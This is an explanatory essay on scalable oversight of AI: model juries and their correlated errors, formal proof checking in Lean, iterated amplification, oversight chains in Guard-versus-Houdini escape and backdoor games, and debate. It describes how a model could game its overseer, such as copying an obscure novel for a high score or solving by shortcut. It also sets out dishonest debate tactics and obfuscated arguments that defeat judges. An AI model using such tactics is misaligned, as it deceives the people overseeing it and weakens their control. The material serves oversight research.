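| 0.3 | 0.070 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.122 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.154 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The bottom two rows are the realistic ones for copies of one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models which of two responses was better and sampled each model several times. Correlations between repeated samples were 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. The smallest Qwen3 model chose correctly 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% as a jury of five. The beta-binomial model predicted jury accuracy to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Juries that mixed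 companies' models were also less accurate than independent jurors would have been.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found much the same with small models that graded answers to test questions. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and majority votes of three judges added 0.06 percentage points. Those judges were even given the correct answer, which nobody has for a new proof.

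Wang and colleagues' juries seem to contradict this. Three samples of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, together scored 82.3, 13 points more than the best of the three alone. But each juror listed the wrong steps it had found, and the jurors discussed the lists rather than voting, after which a moderator drew up a joint verdict. When the researchers replaced the discussion with a majority vote, the juries found only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step. Simply combining the lists produced most of the gain.

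A jury of models can be good at finding flaws even when voting works poorly, because one juror that notices a flaw can point it out to the rest. It still fails when every juror misses the flaw. A jury of five strong models that included GPT-5.4 scored 84.4, barely above the 83.9 that GPT-5.4 scored alone.

The same limit applies to a proof that has passed 64 checks. Suppose half of all flaws are of a kind that a verifier catches 90% of the time, and it never catches the other half. One pass catches 45% of flaws, five passes catch about 50%, and 64 passes still catch about 50%. If each pass had an independent 45% chance of catching any flaw, five passes would catch 95% of them. As with code critics, training with such a verifier would favor the flaws it never catches.

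### Valid steps toward an answer by the wrong method

A checker that finds every wrong step can still approve a solution that its overseer would not want. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) uses the term *solution hacking* for reaching the right answer by a shortcut that avoids the reasoning the problem was meant to require. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root to find that the primes must be near 200,162, then tests nearby odd numbers until a sequence has the right product.

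Nothing in that solution is false. Ren and colleagues argue that such solutions may therefore escape checks that look for errors step by step. They did not measure this, but they did measure how well models detect the shortcuts when asked to. Experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry labeled 300 solutions to hard problems and judged about 35% of them to be hacks. A panel of three strong models, given detailed instructions on what to look for, missed 39% of the hacks.

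In the example with the primes, the model's search does prove the answer. A number has only one factorization into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The complaint is that the model did not show the number theory the problem was testing. Other hacks leave the answer unproved, as when a model guesses a general formula from a few cases. A strict proof verifier should reject those, because nothing justifies the step from the cases to the formula.

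For process supervision, the two kinds need different remedies. A better step checker can catch the guessed formula. To object to the search, the judge must decide whether it was an acceptable way to solve the problem, which can't be determined from any single step.

### Proofs that a small program checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof. A program called Lean's *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect, and they only have to inspect it once because it checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. People therefore don't have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof or rely on a critic to notice errors.

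What remains for people is to make sure that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Lean accepts this one:

```
theorem double (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n + n = n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In words, every natural number below zero equals its own double. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem has no exceptions and the proof is valid. A reader who overlooked the condition `n < 0` would think a computer had confirmed something absurd. In real theorems, such mistakes are harder to spot because they are in definitions that may take pages. Reading those definitions takes expertise, but usually much less than following the proof.

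A person can accept a Lean proof without understanding any of its steps, so Ought's reason for expecting safety doesn't apply here either. But she doesn't have to trust another model's judgment, as someone who relies on a critic does. Formal checking works only for claims that someone can state formally, which excludes most of the steps an AI system would take in designing an airplane.

Two OpenAI releases from 2026 show how formal proofs reduce what readers have to check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, the model that had found the arguments also translated each one into Lean. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry",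 and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained none. Readers could leave the checking of the 249 pages of argument to Lean's kernel and concentrate on the ten statements. If the model also wrote the formal statements, an error could most easily survive there.

The far larger release of October 6 contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported.

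A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would catch a sign error in any argument formalized in it, but it would not detect a hypothesis stronger than the author intended or a citation of the wrong paper.

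For the results without a Lean version, readers have to judge the prose proof, alone or with a model's help. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an account that Melissa Lee wrote for The Conversation. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him, and it was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it from a journal. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That answer doesn't show that the result is wrong. A reader who cannot follow the proof has only one model's proof and another model's rejection of it to go on.

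## Overseers built from many copies of a model: iterated amplification

Having copies of a model vote on the same question helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The copies can instead divide the question, with each answering a part it can handle and a person combining the answers. That person may then be able to judge something that neither they nor a single copy could judge alone. Iterated amplification trains models this way, with each new model learning from a person helped by copies of the previous one.

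In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform such a task or take in enough information to judge how well a system performs it.

### Dividing a question and training on the answer

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A planner might ask one copy of a model which design would serve more people, another which would cost more, and a third what could go wrong with each. She uses the answers to decide, making value judgments such as which risks the city should accept. The model then learns to give the decision she reached with its help. That makes it a better assistant, so she can rely on it for harder subquestions in the next round.

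Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. An expert receives a question, asks the current model a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions. The researchers record each of these decisions.
2. A second model learns from the records to imitate the expert.
3. The imitator takes over the expert's role and works through many more questions, with the current model answering its subquestions.
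4. The current model learns to produce the final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

The imitator is meant to save the expert's time. It should need far fewer examples than the main model, because splitting a question and combining the answers to its parts is easier than answering it unaided. At first, the main model answers at random, so it can only learn the answers the expert could have given alone. Once it has learned those, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions.

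During training, the expert supervises reasoning in steps she can follow, but the finished model answers in one go. Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not reproduce the steps internally. They consider this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. By Ought's standard, though, the finished model is opaque, because people understood the process that generated its training examples but not the model itself.

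### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

The experiments used a hand-written program as the expert, so they tested the training procedure and not human judgment. In one task, the model is given a list showing which item follows each of 64 items. It must then work out where a given number of hops, up to 63, leads from a starting item.

To find the item 13 hops from item 5, the program queries the model for the item 6 hops from item 5, queries it again for the item 6 hops further on, and looks up the last hop itself. The program can always look up single hops correctly, so it can work out 2 or 3 hops without the model. Once the model has learned those, the two together can work out 4 to 7 hops, then 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

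The other tasks were similar puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers, and each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. This smaller number is the most encouraging result, because a person could not practically supply tens of millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more consultations, however.

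Accuracy dropped slightly with each level of depth, because the model answers a harder question correctly only if it gets several easier ones right. The drop stayed small in these tasks, where every split was correct by design. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

They do argue that people probably can. The method assumes only that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone, and even a 10% improvement would give the model something to learn from. Human organizations often outperform individuals, and without office politics, copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people.

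### Summaries of whole books

Three years later, OpenAI researchers including Christiano tried a related method with human judges. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, so the researchers used a fixed rule to split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until it produced a single summary of the book.

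Labelers wrote example summaries at each level and chose the better of two model summaries. At the bottom level, they compared the summary with a passage from the book. Higher up, they compared it only with the summaries below it, which they were instructed to treat as the text. A labeler at the top could therefore check whether a paragraph fairly condensed the few paragraphs beneath it, but relied on the model for the accuracy of those paragraphs.

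This made judging faster. A labeler took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not been trained on, and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that labelers also gave to some human summaries. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

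Labelers also rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next level would have had no reason to doubt this.

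Other information never reaches the higher levels of the tree. Small signs of a growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are a main theme of the book. Less coherent input summaries also made judging harder, and labelers agreed with each other less. Training on every level of the tree was no better than training on the first section of each book.

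A person can use the tree to trace a single claim in the final summary back to the original text. Labelers did not do this during training. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let them consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but this would have complicated the task, and the models could not read enough text to do the same. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so nobody would need to split it up. But an overseer could still realistically be in the labeler's position, seeing a large project only through reports from AI systems.

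### The induction argument

The labeler at the top approved summaries she could not check. Advocates of amplification think such approval can still be justified if she has good reason to trust the models below her, and they have an argument for how she could gain that reason.

The argument works like a proof by induction. It starts with a person whose judgment we trust, working alone. She oversees the training of a model weak enough that she can tell whether it behaves well. She then works with many copies of that model, and together they can oversee a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model is also trustworthy, she adds copies of it for the next round. The gap between the overseer and the model in training stays small in every round.

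Paul Christiano summarized the plan in replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He wants to start with weak agents that do no "problematic optimization", meaning roughly that they do not pursue goals their overseers would reject, then combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any such optimization, and repeat. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds inspections of the model in training, which the person and the model copies helping her carry out each time its target changes.

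If the argument holds, the endorsability ceiling rises with every round. But one failure can compromise every later round, because a model wrongly trusted in the fifth round would help judge the sixth.

### Whether the overseer knows what the model knows

One premise is that the overseer can recognize when the model in training does something bad. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to run the program and check that it solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory chips to send out cellphone signals.

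Christiano calls this difficulty *informed oversight*. He wants the overseer to be able to tell when an action has an undesirable effect that the model was aiming for. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a smarter overseer is not enough. Suppose a strong agent B scores the actions of a weaker agent A. Then A has an incentive to do what B wants only if B's scores are an "efficient estimate" relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict when B will score an action too high or too low.

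Plagiarism is a simple example. A model has to write an original story, which the overseer scores from 0 to 10. If the model writes its own story, it deserves a 6 and gets a 6. The model could instead copy from an obscure novel that was in its training data but that the overseer has never seen. The copy deserves a 0, but the overseer gives it a 9. She may be far more intelligent than the model, but the model has information about the source that she lacks, so training will teach it to copy.

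Byrnes's lidar example had the same problem, since the judge could not see whether the system was really unsure about the legal limit. To solve it, the overseer needs whatever information the model has that bears on whether its action is good, but she doesn't have to understand everything about the model.

Christiano suggests giving the overseer insight into the model's thinking, for example with a second model that explains the first and shares its *weights*, the numbers that store what a network has learned. Shared weights give the explainer access to what the first model has learned, but do not ensure that it can or will put this into words. The summary critic that Saunders and colleagues trained shared all of the summarizer's knowledge, yet still appeared to detect flaws that its critiques did not convey.

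Christiano considers informed oversight a hard problem that amplification depends on. He says that if someone convinced him the problem was impossible to solve, he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed. He says the same about *reliability*, the problem of preventing a model from behaving badly in rare situations its overseers never tested.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

The induction argument also assumes that a group of trustworthy copies is itself trustworthy. Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't follow. He uses the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that the room he sits in appears to understand Chinese. If the room understands Chinese and the man doesn't, the room could also have aims that he doesn't share. For example, he can't get the room to order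 the food he likes, because he doesn't know which characters would do that.

Yudkowsky applies this to a version of the plan that Christiano had described to him, in which people each work for one day and pass messages to one another, and nobody has the whole picture. He calls it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Good people can steer the parts they understand toward good ends. He imagines that each of them knows arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and that together they must invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires calculus. He doesn't see how they could do it unless they were blindly operating a machine that did the thinking. In that case, their good intentions would not influence what the machine used the technique for.

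Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he thinks a system acquires bad aims from specific optimization pressures, not just from its size. One such pressure is a search for whatever wins the approval of people who don't understand it. He wants to combine the parts without creating these pressures, and he concedes that if the group ends up running a search of that kind, "then we're back to square one". He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and he proposes to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results.

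Yudkowsky also argues that amplification cannot exceed what its starting point could eventually reach. A group of copies has only its own judgment of its answers, with no external score like the result of a game of Go. Christiano accepts that amplification works no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he doesn't consider this a serious objection because he expects that people thinking for long enough would reach good enough answers. On this view there is still an endorsability ceiling, set by what a person would approve after unlimited thought, including any errors that remained.

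Ought ran experiments on what it called *factored cognition*, which means solving a problem by dividing the thinking into many small pieces, done by people who each see very little of the problem. In *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each person saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The combined judgments exposed some arguments for false claims, because one of their steps looked implausible. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

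Judging a given step is easier than Yudkowsky's challenge of inventing something new, so the result is weak support for amplification. It is also little evidence on whether larger groups or better instructions would help. A year later, Wu and colleagues cited the experiment when they wrote that it is an open question how far natural tasks can be split up.

An overseer that learns in small pieces can also lack common sense. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* concerns plans to teach a model, in chunks small enough to be safe, to understand its users and accept correction from them. The worry is that the resulting overseer would take language too literally and be unable to judge what a user really wants. The mistake about the heroine's hand was a small example, since the words in the passage do suggest marriage. The overseer could compensate by consulting outside sources, including human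 experts, if it had learned to use them well.

### How errors accumulate

Even if every copy is honest and the question is split well, mistakes add up. Suppose a verdict is right only if all 100 of its sub-answers are right, and each is independently right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the verdict to be right 95% of the time, each sub-answer would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

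If three independent copies answer each subquestion and the majority decides, a sub-answer is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. That happens about 3 times in 10,000, which raises the chance that all 100 sub-answers are right to 97%.

However, copies of one model do not make mistakes independently. The table shows the chance that all 100 sub-answers are right when the copies share some of their mistakes.

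| Share of each copy's mistakes that all copies make | One copy | Majority of three | Limit with any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| Half | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| Nine tenths | 37% | 40% | 40% |

Copies often make the same mistake when they see the same limited text. Three hundred copies that read only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* might all report a marriage proposal. To correct the mistake, one copy would have to read more of the chapter.

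Checking a step directly is even better than having copies of the model vote on it. In the experiment with distances in a network, the program queried the model for the next point on a route and then looked up whether the two points were connected. If they weren't, it gave no distance, because a route with a missing connection is invalid however many copies vote for it.

How much an error matters also depends on how the parts combine. The estimated total cost of a transit system hardly changes if one of 100 small estimates is off by a tenth, but a proof with one false step may prove nothing. A person looking for the false step cannot inspect every branch of a large tree. Debate is a way to explore the same tree with less work, because each side has a reason to lead the judge to the other's mistake.

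### Success rates along a chain of overseers

If amplification doesn't make the overseer smarter than the model it trains, one reply under Yudkowsky's critique mentions that a trusted model only slightly less capable than the new one can be the overseer instead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of such overseers would succeed.

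They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to catch or stop a *Houdini* that is trying to escape oversight. In one, the Guard looks for hidden malicious behavior in a program. In another, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company. They rated each model in both roles with Elo scores, the system chess players use, and compared these with its general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

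*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins about 1 game in 11. In a chain, the first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each step but creates more opportunities to fail. For example, suppose an invented game favors Guards by 400 points when both players have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in either role. The target's general ability is 800 points above the first Guard's.

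| Steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. If the game favored Houdinis at equal ability, a single step would be best, because each additional step would be more likely to fail than succeed.

For a target 400 points above the first Guard, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

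| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which the Guard judges two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which the Guard looks for hidden behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, in which a monitor tries to prevent an escape | 9.4% |

The debate result looks best, but a judge choosing a side at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further for stronger targets.

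These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the chains from the fitted ratings, assuming that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, but a Guard that missed a flaw could pass it on. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The calculation also counts a model as trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it, but beating a model at a game such as Mafia gives little reason to trust it.

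The chain also leaves out the advantage that amplification would add. Each Guard is less capable than its Houdini and works alone, except in Mafia, where five villagers confer. If a person and many copies of a model could outperform the model they were training, as Christiano hopes, each step would be easier than estimated here.

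## Debates that narrow a disagreement to one step, and the long arguments that defeat them

Amplification works through every branch of a divided question, whereas a debate follows only the branch that the two advisers dispute.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two advisers, usually copies of one model, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the adviser who gave the most true, useful information. The game is *zero-sum* (one adviser's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to help the other mislead the judge. Debates are needed only in training, and afterwards the model can answer without one.

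In one example, two advisers debate where a judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one adviser has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt sure, she might have settled on Alaska before hearing about expedited passports. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that her first answer was not the best.

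The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a case, while the opponent needs to show only one flaw. Irving and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis to test in each setting. The rules don't require anyone to lie, and both advisers may give the same answer, but in experiments researchers usually assign one side to lie so they can see whether the honest side wins.

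### From a count of 100 numbers to a single number

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose the judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check 100. Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, but there are 25. She has to split the range in two and give a count for each part, and Bob then chooses which part to dispute.

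| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

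The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up, then finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute about a million numbers would take about 20 splits.

If Alice had correctly said 25, Bob would have had to dispute a correct count at every stage, and the debate would have ended at a number that Alice had classified correctly. The judge would then accept the total after checking one number out of 100. The judge has a good reason to accept it only if Bob would have led her to a mistake if there had been one.

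A judge can sometimes check the last step of a debate without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to whether one statement follows from three others. The three premises are that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The conclusion is that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that this follows, and she accepts the premises because neither adviser disputes them. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at such checks.

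### The comparison with PSPACE

Computer scientists sort problems into *complexity classes* by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial* time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including finding the best move in many board games with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

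Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H*. If *H* answers questions alone, it can handle problems in P. If an adviser proposes a solution *x* and *H* checks it, they can handle NP. With two advisers, Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob makes a reply *y*, and Alice has a winning strategy on question *q* if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The formula means that Alice can make a statement that *H* will accept no matter how Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. A judge limited to easy checks could therefore reward correct answers to questions far beyond what she could verify alone, and this would greatly raise the endorsability ceiling.

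The proof assumes that both advisers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies her test correctly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the error, but for ranges of numbers with hundreds of digits, no computer could count the primes to find out. A real adviser may therefore be unable to find the winning reply that the theorem guarantees.

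### Handwritten digits seen a few pixels at a time

Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen light pixels. In each game, an honest adviser and a liar saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones.

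| How the judge received its pixels | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed to one false digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one false digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The honest adviser had an advantage in both kinds of debate, but a much larger one when the liar had to commit to one answer. The liar's most successful claims were that a 5 was an 8 and that a 4 was a 9. The advisers could reveal only light pixels, so the honest adviser could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been light.

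A search program played both advisers, trying thousands of continuations before each move, so the experiment did not test whether training produces honest models. The judge also lacked information rather than understanding. Both advisers could see everything relevant, so the experiment could not test what happens when neither knows where the flaw is.

### Dishonest tactics in debates about physics

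*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required little mathematics. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

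At first the debaters could write whatever they liked. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the right answer. When the honest debater asked an awkward question, the dishonest one ignored it, pretended not to understand it or replied with a new question. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team therefore narrowed the debates in stages. Each debater stated a few claims and objected to specific claims by the other, and the next round concerned only one of those objections. The judge based her verdict on the final round, when the dispute should have been about something small. She was told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so she could treat any claim they agreed on as true.

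Dishonest debaters found ways around this too. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, lists the rules the team added in response. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, leaving no false claim to attack, so the new rules let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion. A dishonest debater could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same question. To prevent this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score each time they chose what to discuss next. A debater who knows where the mistake is recovers these points by winning, while a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument only loses them.

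Dishonest debaters could also exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, exaggerating gains 0.02 points over the honest answer 98% of the time and loses 5.3 points the other 2%, for an average loss of about 0.09.

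### Cross-examination

Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. In the debate about ice, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it does end up under water, but the total water pushed aside need not increase. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but no increase occurs. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

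To stop this, the team introduced *cross-examination*. Under the rules for AI debaters, a copy of a debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

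The method works best when both debaters are copies of one model, because the honest one can then predict the other's answers. Because human debaters can't be copied, the researchers proposed putting the question to a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

Cross-examination works like commitment in the digit experiment, where the liar did much worse when it chose one false digit in advance. But an honest debater still has to know which claim to attack.

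### Arguments that neither debater can fault

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, water squirts equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so water squirted farther from it. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

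Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find. They describe how a debater could build one to defend a false answer. The debater picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle, then argues that A is true and that A implies the answer. Exactly one of these statements is false, but nobody knows which. Supporting each statement in the same way gives four statements, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds, and only one is false at each stage.

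One of Barnes and Christiano's examples, simplified here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor from 2 up to some number X, and none from X up to its square root. An honest opponent can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors, but would have to be able to factor it to know which of the two claims is false each time the range is split. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had studied, and those arguments looked much like honest ones.

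This evidence is suggestive but informal. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described the work as fiddling around more than running experiments, and said the team had not robustly shown that the tactic works. The team mostly constructed such arguments and judged for themselves that the arguments would be hard to refute. In a 2025 discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she added that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Later experiments measured the accuracy of human judges, but Irving wrote in the same discussion that these experiments had been too small or too limited to detect this problem.

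### A hundred steps with one hidden flaw

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The honest opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is wrong. The judge will examine one step, and the opponent can only choose it at random, which exposes the flaw 1 time in 100. Otherwise the judge examines a correct step, finds nothing wrong with it, and the dishonest debater wins.

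Suppose an honest debater presents a correct argument of 100 steps, and a dishonest opponent claims it has a flaw but can't say where. The judge examines one step and finds nothing wrong. This debate looks the same to her as the 99 in which the liar won. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, her check lowers her estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%.

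The judge could instead reject any long argument that the opponent says has a flaw neither side can find. Liars would then gain nothing from obfuscated arguments, but they could defeat any correct long argument by claiming it has such a flaw. The table compares the judge's options for 100 correct arguments and 100 arguments with one hidden flaw each.

| Judge's rule | Correct arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Steps checked per argument |
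|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the chosen step is wrong | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Reject if the opponent alleges a flaw it can't locate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every step | 100 | 0 | up to 100 |

The honest debater can't always give a shorter argument. Experts often know an answer through concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks. To convince the judge, they have to replace each shortcut with small steps she can follow, and the resulting argument may be so long that even they could not find an error in it. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, each had about 30 parts before they had expanded half of it. The debaters often disagreed only slightly about each part. In the largest disagreements, one gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

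One commenter suggested that the honest debater could open a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reason for suspicion may be hard to explain to the judge. For example, someone who has worked many physics problems may feel that one approach will become messy and another won't.

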